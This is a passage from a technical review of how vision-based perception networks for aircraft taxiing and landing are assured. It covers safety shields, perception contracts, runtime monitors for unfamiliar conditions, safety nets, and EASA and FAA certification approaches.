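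(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. If a command is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it only if the required probability of safety is below 0.54.

Each shield ran 200 times for 20 steps on a TaxiNet model with error rates from real perception data, and again with the error data from the TurtleBot4 study. The error rates were drawn at random from their intervals. For each shield, the table gives the setting with the fewest failures.

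| Error data | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Intervals and memory | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| TaxiNet | Single error rates and memory | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| TaxiNet | Current reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| TurtleBot4 | Intervals and memory | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| TurtleBot4 | Conformal sets | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |

The conformal shield prevented more failures mainly by stopping nearly every run. At the settings that let the most runs finish, it completed 25% of runs, while the shield with single error rates and memory completed 38%. When the researchers searched the intervals for the error rates that caused the most failures, the interval shield on TaxiNet still failed in only 27% of runs but got stuck in 34.5%.

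Memory helps, but none of these shields comes close to what an aircraft needs. A failure rate of one in four over 20 steps is far above Denney and Pai's illustrative target of one runway departure per million taxi operations. The formal guarantee is weaker still, since with a required probability of 0.95 per step, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, while 66% of the runs avoided failure. Scarbro and Mangal also assumed no distribution shift when they compared the two approaches, so the results do not show which would work better in fog.

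### Perception contracts

Engineers can also start from the aircraft's safety requirement and derive a limit on the network's estimation error for each state and environment. This limit, called a perception contract, is tight enough to prove the whole system safe.

Suppose, in a simplified example that ignores heading, that the aircraft moves sideways by at most 0.3 m per step and always steers towards the side where the network places the centreline. To stay within 2 m, it must steer the right way whenever it is more than 1.7 m out. The contract is therefore

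|estimated CTE − true CTE| < |true CTE| whenever |true CTE| > 1.7 m

Closer to the line, any error is acceptable, because a single step in the wrong direction cannot take the aircraft more than 2 m from the line. A network that is off by 1 m everywhere meets the contract, but a network that is perfect near the line still violates it if it outputs zero when the aircraft is 1.8 m away.

The proof about the aircraft includes no assumptions about light or weather, so engineers don't have to repeat it for a new environment. They only have to check whether the network still meets the contract there. Testing can bound how often violations occur but cannot rule them out.

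If the network breaks the contract on some images, the proof no longer applies. Watson and colleagues point out that contracts don't quantify how safe the system then is. The aircraft might recover from a single violation or leave the runway, and a Markov chain can be used to estimate how often each would happen. Peper and colleagues add that nobody had yet studied such methods under a change in the image distribution.

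### Regenerating the calibration data

When conditions change in a measurable way, it may be possible to change the calibration data with them. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) propose this for a vehicle that predicts the movements of others around it. They assume that the vehicle can observe a quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, that describes the current environment. They train a generative model to produce typical prediction errors for any value of this quantity. During operation, the vehicle measures the quantity, generates several hundred errors for the measured value and uses them as calibration scores.

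Generated errors will not match real ones exactly, so the team widens the margin. It can measure the mismatch as the furthest any score would have to move to turn the generated distribution into the real one. If that distance is at most 0.3 m and C is 0.8 m, a margin of 1.1 m restores the guarantee.

They tested the method in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, using ten environments that differed in where the obstacles were heading. They observed the obstacles' average sideways speed. Five environments supplied training data for the generative model, and the other five were new to it. With the widened margin, coverage reached the 90% target in all ten environments and the vehicle almost never collided. With fixed calibration data, the vehicle collided often when it planned its whole route at the start, and much less often when it kept replanning. Generating 500 to 1,000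 scores and planning the next move took less than half a second.

The method depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the observed quantity captures everything about the environment that affects the errors. For taxiing, engineers might use the visibility reported by the airport, but a system that adjusts only for visibility would not account for the aircraft's own shadow on a clear afternoon. The second is that the engineers know a limit on the mismatch, which Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge is impossible without any prior knowledge. For a new value of the quantity, they use data from the nearest values they have seen. This is most likely to work when the new environment lies between two training environments, as four of their five did. An aircraft calibrated only at visibilities of 2,000 m and above would have no nearby data to use at 200 m. The team tested the method on the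 movements of two obstacles, not on errors in reading camera images, which may change less smoothly.

### What remains of each guarantee after a shift

Suppose that engineers have measured a taxiing network's errors only in clear weather at noon, and the aircraft then taxis in fog.

| Method | Guarantee at noon | Guarantee in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain from one error table | Chance of failure, if the table is exact | None without a new table |
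| Interval model | Lower limit on safety, at a stated confidence | The same limit, if the error rates in fog stay within the noon ranges |
| Interval model with Peper and colleagues' check | The same | The noon limit, with a confidence calculated from labelled images in fog |
| Standard conformal prediction | Average coverage | None |
| Perception contract | Safety, if the network meets the contract | Safety, if the network still meets it |
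| Regenerated calibration data | Average coverage | Average coverage, if visibility explains the change and the mismatch has a known limit |

Every entry in the last column other than "none" depends on a condition, and checking it requires labelled images from fog or something close to it. A developer who has such images can use them most directly to build a new error table, which gives the risk in fog itself. Peper and colleagues' check can show only whether the noon limit still applies. If the confidence is zero, the aircraft may still be safe in fog, but the developer has to build a new model to find out.

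Labelled images collected before approval cannot cover conditions that nobody anticipated. If the aircraft encounters such a condition, all of these calculations will still give the same reassuring results unless an onboard system detects that the images have changed.

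## Detecting unfamiliar conditions during operation

A runtime monitor is software that runs alongside the perception network and raises an alarm when the network's estimates may be unreliable. It has no access to the true CTE during a taxi run, so it relies on indirect signs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check: whether the vehicle is inside its ODD, whether the image resembles the training data, or whether the network's own behaviour suggests an error.

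### Checking the stated conditions

An ODD monitor checks whether quantities such as the time, the aircraft's GPS position and the airport's reported visibility are within the limits in the ODD. It needs no learned component, so engineers can approve it like other aircraft software. It can also keep the aircraft parked if the airport reports fog before the run begins.

A monitor that checks conditions against the limits of the operational design domain (ODD) misses anything those limits don't cover. For example, if an ODD allows clear weather and afternoon operation, separate limits on weather and time of day will accept clear afternoons, when Fremont and colleagues found that the aircraft's shadow caused errors. Engineers can write a rule for that combination only if they already know it matters.

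Even a sensible limit on operating conditions can be too coarse. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a taxiing network that fails at different times of day depending on where the aircraft starts. From 110 m along the runway, the aircraft leaves the runway in the morning but not at night, because a runway marking that triggers the error is bright in the morning and hard to see in the dark. From 190 m, it leaves the runway only at night. Allowing taxiing only by day would prevent the night failure but not the morning one.

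### Measuring how unusual an image is

An OOD monitor compares the image, or the features that the network computes from it, with the training set. One standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance D:

D² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

z is the list of features for the new image, and m is the average of those features over the training images. S is their covariance, which measures how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.

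Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. An image with values of 1.5 and 1.5 has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5 from the average, while an image with values of 1.5 and −1.5 has a distance of 6.7, although neither value is unusual by itself. The distance can therefore detect an odd combination, such as a sharp shadow in afternoon light, that separate limits on each feature would miss. Other monitors use a network trained on familiar images to compress and rebuild each image, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

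The network may give a correct estimate for an unusual image and fail on one that looks ordinary. For example, a newly painted hangar beside the runway may increase the image's distance from the training data without affecting the CTE estimate. Following earlier work by Guerin and colleagues, Dario and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity is at best a rough guide to error. They also note that most of these detectors are designed for image classification and very few for object detection.

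In its guidance, EASA asks developers to monitor a network's internal representation of the situation as well as its inputs and outputs. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, to find runway corners in LARD 2.0 images. They then split its internal features into 512 recurring patterns. They classified a pattern as content, such as a runway edge, if it was about equally active in all four image sources they used, and otherwise as style, such as haze or colour.

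The monitor uses 34 of the 512 patterns, and 78% of those 34 are content patterns. It raises an alarm when it finds too few of the patterns the task needs. On an artificial test set, it had an AUROC of 0.96, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad image gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But a pattern that is stable across image sources can still mislead the network. In a taxiing network, the edge of the grass would probably count as content. A network that infers CTE from that edge would get it wrong on a narrower runway, and the monitor would raise no alarm.

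### Estimating the network's own uncertainty

Engineers can train an ensemble, a set of networks with the same design but different starting weights, and measure how much their estimates differ. The networks should agree on familiar images. In an unfamiliar environment they may diverge, because the training images did little to determine their outputs for such scenes. They can also agree on a wrong estimate, for example if they have all learned to infer cross-track error (CTE) from the edge of the grass.

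A single network can instead output an uncertainty with each estimate. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, did this for the four corners of a runway, with funding from A³ by Airbus. For each corner coordinate, their network outputs a position μ and a standard deviation σ, both in pixels. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for one coordinate with true position y is, apart from a constant,

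(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

If the network is off by 2 pixels, this loss is 7.3 for σ = 0.5, 1.2 for σ = 2 and 2.3 for σ = 10. Training therefore pushes σ towards the typical error on similar images.

The team trained on 10,093 images from the first LARD dataset and validated on 1,261, each cropped to 224 by 224 pixels around the runway. The best of three convolutional networks had an average error of 0.5 pixels, and all three ran at 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop. For the network the team examined further, σ was typically about 1 pixel and slightly too small, and they suggest increasing it by about 20%.

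They split the images at random, so these figures describe performance in familiar conditions. They warn that the network may be badly wrong on unfamiliar images and still output a small σ, so they added a check based on the shape of the runway.

### Checking the corners against the runway

The check adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty signal. Four corners give eight measured coordinates, two more than the six unknowns in the aircraft's position and orientation. The software finds the position and orientation that best fit all four corners, giving less weight to corners with a large σ. It then calculates where the real runway's corners should appear from that position, divides each difference from the network's output by σ, squares the results and adds them up.

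If the errors follow the predicted distributions, this sum has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so it exceeds a threshold t with probability exp(−t/2). A threshold of 9.2 gives false alarms on 1% of images. If the true errors are 20% larger than predicted, the sum grows by 44% and the same threshold gives false alarms on 4% of images, or more than one a second at 30 images per second.

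To test the check, the team shifted the far end of the runway by 184 m in the network's outputs, an error the network had made on one of the images. The sums were clearly larger for the altered outputs than for the unaltered ones. The fault was large and artificial, and the team calls for further studies with real images.

The check cannot detect corner errors that are consistent with one another. If all four corners shift in the same way, a slightly different aircraft position may fit them perfectly. The team acknowledges that the check becomes less effective as the corner errors become more correlated. The check would also accept the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions.

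A taxiing network that outputs only CTE and heading error provides no redundant measurement to check them against. Engineers could instead compare successive estimates, which would reveal sudden errors but not constant ones. An aircraft moving at 5 m/s and pointing 10° off the runway's direction moves 0.3 m sideways in a third of a second, so a 2 m jump in the CTE estimate in that time must be an error.

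### Predicting safety from recent images

Some monitors predict the danger to the vehicle instead of the perception error. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) does this for an aircraft taxiing in X-Plane by forecasting its distance from the centreline and its heading. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin use recent camera images to predict the probability that a vehicle will be safe a set number of frames ahead. They tested the method on a simulated racing car, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and a small real car.

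In the most accurate version for the racing car, one network compresses each image into a short code, another forecasts the codes that will follow, and an evaluator classifies the forecast state as safe or unsafe. This version wrongly predicted safety in 18% of the cases that were unsafe 60 frames later and 36% of those that were unsafe 180 frames later (specificities of 0.82 and 0.64).

The evaluator was also sensitive to unfamiliar images. A version that works on whole images judged 0.4% of unsafe states to be safe on ordinary racing-car images, but misjudged 53% on a set of 500 distorted images. The forecasting process caused these distortions, so the result does not show how the evaluator would perform in new weather. The team reduced the figure to 7% by making altered copies of each image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and adjusting the evaluator to give the same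 confident answer for every copy. This method needs no labels, but it rewards agreement rather than accuracy, so in fog it could make the evaluator more confident in a wrong answer.

Mao and colleagues rely on the conformal margins around the predicted probability to widen in new driving situations. But they calculate the margins in advance, one for each range of predictions, so a confident prediction on an unfamiliar image gets the margin that suited confident predictions on familiar images.

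### Widening the safety margin

In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) make the vehicle more cautious as uncertainty grows, instead of raising an alarm at a fixed threshold. On familiar data with known answers, they divide each error by its uncertainty score and keep the largest ratio, r. For a new reading with score u, the controller assumes that the estimate may be wrong by up to r × u.

In an invented taxiing example, r is 2 m. At a score of 0.2, the controller allows for an error of 0.4 m and steers back once the estimated distance from the centreline reaches 1.6 m. At a score of 0.8, it steers back at an estimated 0.4 m. At a score above 1, no estimate can show that the aircraft is within 2 m, so it has to stop.

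Yun and Azizan tested the method on a simulated small car that used lidar to avoid an obstacle. They trained its network on small round obstacles, then tested it on much larger squares, triangles and stars. One version of the method measured uncertainty with an ensemble, and the other used SCOD, which needs only one network and checks whether the network's output depends on its weights in a way that is unusual for the training data. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

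| Controller | Reached the goal | Stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margin from an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The ensemble detected unfamiliar readings better than SCOD, with an AUROC of 0.997 against 0.956, but its scores rose so much that the car got stuck in two thirds of runs. The car did far better with SCOD, although SCOD's margin contained the true distance to the obstacle only 21% of the time. The lack of collisions therefore does not show that the margin was a valid limit on the error. SCOD's result also depended on discarding calibration readings with unusual scores. With all readings included, the car got stuck in 72% of runs.

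A second test, on a simulated four-legged robot with a camera, is closer to taxiing in fog. The researchers trained its network on a ball in high-contrast scenes and tested it on a cube in a washed-out scene that imitated dense fog. The robot hit the cube in 97 of 100 runs without a margin and in none with either margin. By the rule of three, the true collision rate with a margin could be as high as 3%. The robot had no goal to reach, so the test does not show how much the extra caution would interfere with a task.

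### What the vehicle does after an alarm

A taxiing aircraft can slow down or stop, as in the system Asaadi and colleagues built. At 5 m/s and with gentle braking of 1 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop. If it points 10° off the runway's direction, it moves 2.2 m sideways over that distance, so it would end up outside the 2 m limit even if it started on the centreline. The alarm has to come before the heading error grows that large. Stopping also blocks the runway for other aircraft.

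An aircraft about to land cannot stop, but it can go around, climbing away to try again or divert. It can do this without the camera finding the runway. LARD 2.0's range ends 280 m from the threshold. An airliner at a typical approach speed of about 70 m/s covers that distance in about four seconds, so a late alarm leaves little time to decide.

Handing control to a pilot also takes time, because the pilot first has to understand the situation. Fog that blocks the camera's view may also block the pilot's. The system could instead switch to a simpler function, such as satellite navigation, but Yun and Azizan point out that fallback controllers can fail if they react too late. A fallback should also use a different source of information, since a backup network with the same camera would probably fail in the same fog.

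### Safety nets and certification

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies a fallback with an unusually strong guarantee. Its networks advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft, using three or four numbers such as the other aircraft's distance and bearing. A table already contains the right advice for every point on a grid of these numbers, but such tables are too large for current aircraft computers, so the networks serve as a compressed copy. The team ran each network on every grid point and, wherever it was wrong, stored the right answer in a smaller table. In operation, the software checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry, so its advice is right at every grid point.

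| Advice | Networks | Grid points per network | Network correct | Size with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left or right | 40 | 53,792 | 99.65% | 4.8 MiB |
| Climb or descend | 9 | 4,053,465 | 97.77% | 223 MiB |

A full table would need at least 4 GiB. The combined system is correct at every grid point, however poor the network, because a worse network only needs a larger table of corrections. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA objectives on generalisation and verification, since the developers have checked every grid point. The guarantee does not cover values between grid points, which the software rounds to the nearest one. The tables also come from simplified research versions of a real collision-avoidance system.

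A safety net can support certification if engineers can list every input and know the right answer to each. They can do neither for camera images. Even 8-by-16-pixel greyscale images with 256 brightness levels allow about 10³⁰⁸ pictures. A safety net could correct a learned steering controller, because the controller's only inputs are cross-track error and heading error. Dividing cross-track error into 0.1 m steps from −8 m to 8 m and heading error into 0.5° steps from −30° to 30° gives 19,481 combinations. But if the perception network supplied the wrong cross-track error, the safety net would return a command that didn't suit the vehicle's actual position.

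### False alarms when unfamiliar conditions are rare

Suppose 100 of 100,000 taxi runs take place in unfamiliar conditions, and a monitor gives each run one score. The monitor's AUROC is 0.96, and the scores for familiar and unfamiliar runs follow bell curves of equal width. The engineers can choose between thresholds such as these.

| Threshold | Unfamiliar runs detected | Unfamiliar runs missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
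|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 20,300 | 0.5% |
| Medium | 56 | 44 | 1,000 | 5% |
| High | 27 | 73 | 100 | 21% |

At the low threshold, the monitor interrupts one familiar run in five, and at the high one it misses nearly three quarters of the unfamiliar runs. Even with an AUROC of 0.997, it could detect 95 unfamiliar runs while raising about 1,200 false alarms, so only 7% of its alarms would be correct.

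Missed alarms matter even when they are rare. If the aircraft leaves the runway in 10% of the runs with a missed alarm, five missed alarms per 100,000 runs lead to five runway departures per million runs. That is five times Denney and Pai's illustrative target, before counting departures from any other cause.

Scoring each image separately makes false alarms more common. A 2,000 m run at 5 m/s, with three images a second, produces 1,200 images. If each image has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 70% of familiar runs will have at least one. Engineers can require several alarms in a row, but this delays the response. If the false alarms continue, crews may begin to ignore them.

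### The monitor has a training environment too

Engineers often choose a monitor and set its threshold using examples of unfamiliar images. They may pick fog, night and rain because they can photograph or simulate them. The detection rate they measure applies only to those conditions, just as a network's test error measured at noon applies only to noon. A monitor tuned on fog might respond mainly to low contrast. Sharp shadows raise contrast, so the monitor could give a clear afternoon a lower alarm score than usual.

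Defenders of monitors can argue that a monitor's task is easier than the network's. In fog, a monitor only has to recognise that the image is unlike the familiar ones, while the network has to estimate CTE from it. The monitor can also err on the side of caution. Engineers can set its threshold using only familiar images, for example at the score that only 0.1% of them exceed, without predicting what unfamiliar images will look like.

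This answers the objection for false alarms but not for missed detections. The threshold determines how often the monitor interrupts familiar runs, but the monitor's detection rate also depends on whether scores rise in unfamiliar conditions. If the scores barely rise, no threshold will work well. Caution also has a drawback, as the stuck cars in Yun and Azizan's test show. This drawback is easier to accept in taxiing, where a needless stop mostly causes delay, than in landing, where a needless go-around means flying another approach.

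Developers can test whether a monitor is cautious enough by withholding one known condition at a time from tuning. They could tune it on night and rain, measure how often it detects fog, and then repeat the test withholding night, then rain. A monitor that detects every withheld condition is more likely to detect one they did not anticipate, although the test includes only conditions someone thought of.

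## How aviation authorities propose to approve learned perception

Before an aircraft can use a perception network in service, the network's developer has to convince an aviation authority that it is safe enough for its task. The authority is EASA in the European Union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both accept that existing standards for aircraft software do not suit learned components, and neither has finished replacing them.

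### Design assurance levels

The amount of evidence an authority requires depends on how much harm a failure could do. Engineers give each part of an aircraft a design assurance level (DAL). A failure could be catastrophic at level A, hazardous at B, major at C and minor at D, and would not affect safety at E. According to *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024), engineers use ARP4761A to classify each possible failure and set a maximum probability per flight hour for it. ARP4754B covers the development of the whole system, DO-178C covers its software, and DO-254 covers its complex electronic hardware.

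The level a network needs depends on how it is used. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) considers a network that reads airport signs through a forward-facing camera. If it only shows the signs to the pilot, level D is enough. If it can trigger the brakes when the aircraft is about to pass a holding position without permission, it needs level C. For autonomous taxiing, it needs level B or A, depending on the category of aircraft.

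At level C, DO-178C requires engineers to trace each detailed software requirement to a broader one, and to show that their tests have run every statement in the code. Nobody can trace two million learned weights to requirements. The coverage requirement, however, is far too easy to meet. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test image can achieve 100% coverage.

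### The W-shaped process

EASA developed learning assurance partly through two joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes camera-based systems for aircraft. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and verification up the right. The first project, in 2019 and 2020, added a second V for data and training, which makes a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report on the second project, describes the steps.

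Developers start by setting requirements. They state the conditions in which the whole system will operate, which EASA calls the operational domain, and derive the learned component's operational design domain (ODD) from them. (Car engineers use "ODD" for the whole vehicle's conditions.) *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) quotes an EASA objective to trace the component's parameters back to the system's. For a taxiing aircraft, the operational domain might specify only daylight, but the camera's ODD would need to include the height of the sun and its direction relative to the runway, since these determine where the aircraft's shadow falls.

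The developers then collect and label images. Before training, they choose the error measure, the network designs to try and the rule for selecting one of the trained networks. They then train the networks and run the selected one on the test set.

Next, the developers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the one used for training. For instance, storing each weight with fewer digits makes a network faster but slightly changes its estimates. If an estimate of 2.03 m becomes 1.98 m, the system no longer detects that the aircraft has crossed the 2 m limit. The developers therefore have to check the converted network's accuracy again, along with its speed and memory use. A separate check then establishes whether the developers used each dataset correctly and whether the datasets still match the requirements. Finally, conventional tests show whether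 the whole system meets its own requirements.

### Complete and representative data

EASA says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the data for training, validation and testing must "accurately represent the conditions under which the system will operate". Its guidance, as Werner and colleagues quote it, also treats the ODD as "a framework for the selection, collection, and preparation of the data". Two objectives in the guidance, DM-07 and DM-08, concern data quality. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise them as a duty to define requirements for complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, and to verify that the data meet those requirements.

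A dataset is complete if it covers the whole ODD, and representative if conditions occur in it about as often as in service. These aims can conflict. Suppose a taxiing network's ODD consists of the 20 combinations of weather and time of day that Asaadi and colleagues simulated, and that fog at dawn makes up 0.5% of operations. A representative test set of 12,000 images would contain only 60 images of fog at dawn. Even if the network made no errors on those 60, its true error rate in fog at dawn could still be 5%.

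The developers could instead collect 600 images for each combination, which also comes to 12,000. If the network made no errors on any of them, they could claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1% in all 20 conditions at once, because

−ln(0.05 / 20) / 0.01 ≈ 600

The developers could then calculate the overall error rate by weighting the error rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs in service. Since frames from one morning are not independent, they would need frames from many foggy mornings, which could take years to collect at one airport.

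For landing, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) avoids part of this problem by limiting where the system may be used. It describes a runway detector at level C that may fail on at most 1 in 10,000 approaches. The developers train it on every runway where it will operate, and call the result "healthy overfitting". The network then encounters no new airports in operation, although the weather or paint at a known airport may be new. A developer who takes this approach should test on later images of the same airports instead of images of other airports, because this matches how the system will be used. By the rule of three, supporting the failure limit directly would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. The system also could not help a pilot who had to divert to an airport outside the training set.

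### The evidence behind the rules

The first EASA and Daedalean project studied a landing guidance system, and the second studied a system that detects other aircraft. Both relied on generalisation bounds, which limit how far a network's error on new data can exceed its measured error. Engineers would use the limit in the safety assessment as the network's failure rate. But according to Cima and colleagues, any such guarantee requires a check that incoming images fit the distribution identified during development. The safety argument therefore depends on how well the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor performs this check.

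Under objective LM-04, EASA asks developers for quantifiable generalisation bounds. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues investigated how to meet this objective in *MLEAP*, a two-year study for EASA that ended in 2024. They found that some bounds based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who chose the network with the better bound would tend to get the one that does worse on new data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants typically combine theoretical analysis with extensive tests on varied data. The tests probably have to provide most of the evidence, because bounds for a change of environment are so hard to compute.

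MLEAP also looked for ways to measure whether a dataset is complete and representative. The team identified more than fifteen factors that affect these properties, drew on over 80 references and tested the most promising methods. No method isolated even a few of the factors. Each gave a vague result that an expert had to interpret, and none was enough on its own for any problem. The team recommends using the ODD to specify the data in advance, then using the trained network's behaviour to find what is missing, much as Fremont and colleagues did with TaxiNet.

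MLEAP's three test cases were transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on parked aircraft and avoiding collisions between drones. Only damage detection uses a camera, and an inspector can choose the light and retake the picture. MLEAP therefore provides little evidence about how to judge a dataset for taxiing or landing, where the system has to work in whatever light there is.

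### Taking a sign reader through DO-178C

In a research exercise, Dmitriev and colleagues tried to show that their sign reader could meet DO-178C at level C, judging compliance themselves. One network could not meet every objective, so they used two, with a monitor that compares their outputs. Different people built the two networks. One has a 19-layer core, runs in MATLAB and learned from images made with the flight simulator FlightGear, while the other has a 50-layer core, runs in Python and learned from images made with another simulator, X-Plane. The team argues that each network then needs to meet only level D for the whole system to reach level C.

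The monitor marks the output as invalid if the networks classify the sign differently or if the IoU of their boxes is below 0.32. This limit is lenient, since two boxes of equal size pass even if one is shifted sideways by half its width. The team chose it to keep the system's output available more than 95% of the time, not from an analysis of how large an error would be dangerous.

The written data requirements call for images from the airports at San Francisco, Boston and San Diego, covering four kinds of weather, four times of day and three ranges each of distance, camera height and sideways offset. The team tagged every image with its conditions so that software could count how many images supported each requirement. Of the 552 images in one count, 228 show fair weather, 72 show afternoons and 48 show snow.

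The requirements count images for each condition separately, so a dataset can meet them and still lack many combinations of conditions. There are 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations, so 552 images can cover at most 43% of them. For example, all 48 snow images could show morning scenes without breaking any requirement.

The table groups the 23 objectives the team analysed, all of which apply at level C but not at level D. In this standard, "low-level requirements" are the detailed specification from which programmers write code. The team counts the trained network as that specification.

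| Objectives | Number | Evidence | How met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level requirements exist | 1 | The trained networks | Directly |
| High-level requirements are verifiable and follow standards; their algorithms are accurate | 3 | Peer review of the written requirements | Directly |
| Low-level requirements and architecture are accurate, consistent and fit the high-level requirements | 5 | Tests of the networks | Directly |
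| Low-level requirements and architecture follow standards | 2 | Peer review of the networks | Directly |
| Simulation cases, procedures and results are correct | 3 | Check of the test data's coverage; peer review | Directly |
| Final code matches the low-level requirements and is robust; its tests are correct | 4 | Tests and reviews of the networks, not of code on aircraft hardware | On the model only |
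| Derived requirements go to the safety assessment | 1 | Two networks and a monitor | By architecture |
| Low-level requirements trace to high-level ones | 1 | Two networks and a monitor | By architecture |
| Tests cover all low-level requirements | 1 | Two networks and a monitor | By architecture |
| Tests run every statement | 1 | Two networks and a monitor | By architecture |
| Tests cover the links between software parts | 1 | None; ordinary methods could provide it | Counted as by architecture |

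Dmitriev and colleagues report that they met 14 objectives directly, four on the model, and five through the architecture. Only four of those five depend on the architecture, because the team left the links between software parts out of the study.

The 14 direct results vary in strength. Peer review can establish that a requirement is clear, but reviewers cannot tell from a network's design what it has learned. The tests are more informative. The second network had an average precision of 100% on its test set, but its training and test images were all simulated, so the result is no evidence of how it performs on real signs.

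### The objectives that remain hard

A derived requirement is one that designers introduce themselves rather than take from the higher-level requirements. Safety assessors need to know about it because it may create a new hazard. A taxiing network that estimates cross-track error from the edge of the grass has in effect added the requirement that the runway be 45 m wide. No one wrote this requirement down or could find it by reading the weights. Engineers cannot trace the network's behaviour to requirements for the same reason. Coverage is also hard to demonstrate, because there is no accepted measure of when a network has been tested enough.

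If two networks rarely make the same mistake, using both can limit the damage from these problems, though it does not solve them. Dmitriev and colleagues report how closely the two boxes matched, but not how often both networks misread the same sign. Experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that even very different networks often fail on the same images. The data for both sign readers also come from the same three airports, so an unfamiliar sign at a fourth could mislead both.

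EASA might not accept the lower level for each network either. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower assurance level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. Dmitriev and colleagues justify the lower level by redundancy, which is a stronger reason, but they would still have to show that the networks fail independently.

EASA's 2023 guidance has no objectives corresponding to those on derived requirements, traceability and coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues see possible gaps elsewhere in the guidance, such as the lack of a rule for checking test procedures. EASA may have deliberately replaced traceability and coverage with objectives on data and generalisation because traceability and coverage do not work for networks. The replacement objectives are relevant to how networks fail, but MLEAP's results show that developers do not yet have reliable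 ways to meet them.

### European rules in late 2026

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that would turn its guidance into formal specifications. EASA presents it as a response to the requirements of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with people (Level 2). AVweb reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will connect the general rules to existing regulations in each area of aviation.

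The June 2026 concept paper adds advanced automation (Level 3), in which the human user may be remote or absent. It also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. None of this guidance is binding yet. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that, for now, EASA handles applications through special conditions and project-specific agreements based on the concept papers.

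EASA will at first accept only components that learned from labelled data before entering service, and none at level A or B. This rules out the autonomous version of the sign reader, and probably a taxiing network that steers an airliner by itself. A display that shows the pilot the distance from the centreline could qualify. EASA included an automatic taxiing project with Boeing among the use cases in its 2024 concept paper, but applied the guidelines only partly to those cases. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 systems, or Level 3 systems that a person can override, before 2035.

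Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that both authorities could accept, as they accepted DO-178C. Committee slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The standard missed that target, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so the first developers to use the standard may not have examples to follow.

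The first edition will also cover nothing above level C, and only supervised learning completed before deployment. Even if published on schedule, it would provide no route to approval for a network that steers an aircraft at level A or B.

### The American approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. An applicant proposes how to show that a particular learned component is safe, and the applicant and the FAA record the agreed method in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins Aerospace, describe how Collins did this for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function so that both sides could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. It submitted the network's design, its ODD, the origin of its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper on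 the method. The network does not use a camera, so the case is a weak precedent for perception networks, whose inputs are much harder to list.

The FAA's main concern about the joint standard is that it emphasises the development process over the finished network. The FAA wants requirements and evidence on six characteristics of the network itself:

- how closely its outputs match the modelling data
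- its behaviour inside and outside the ODD
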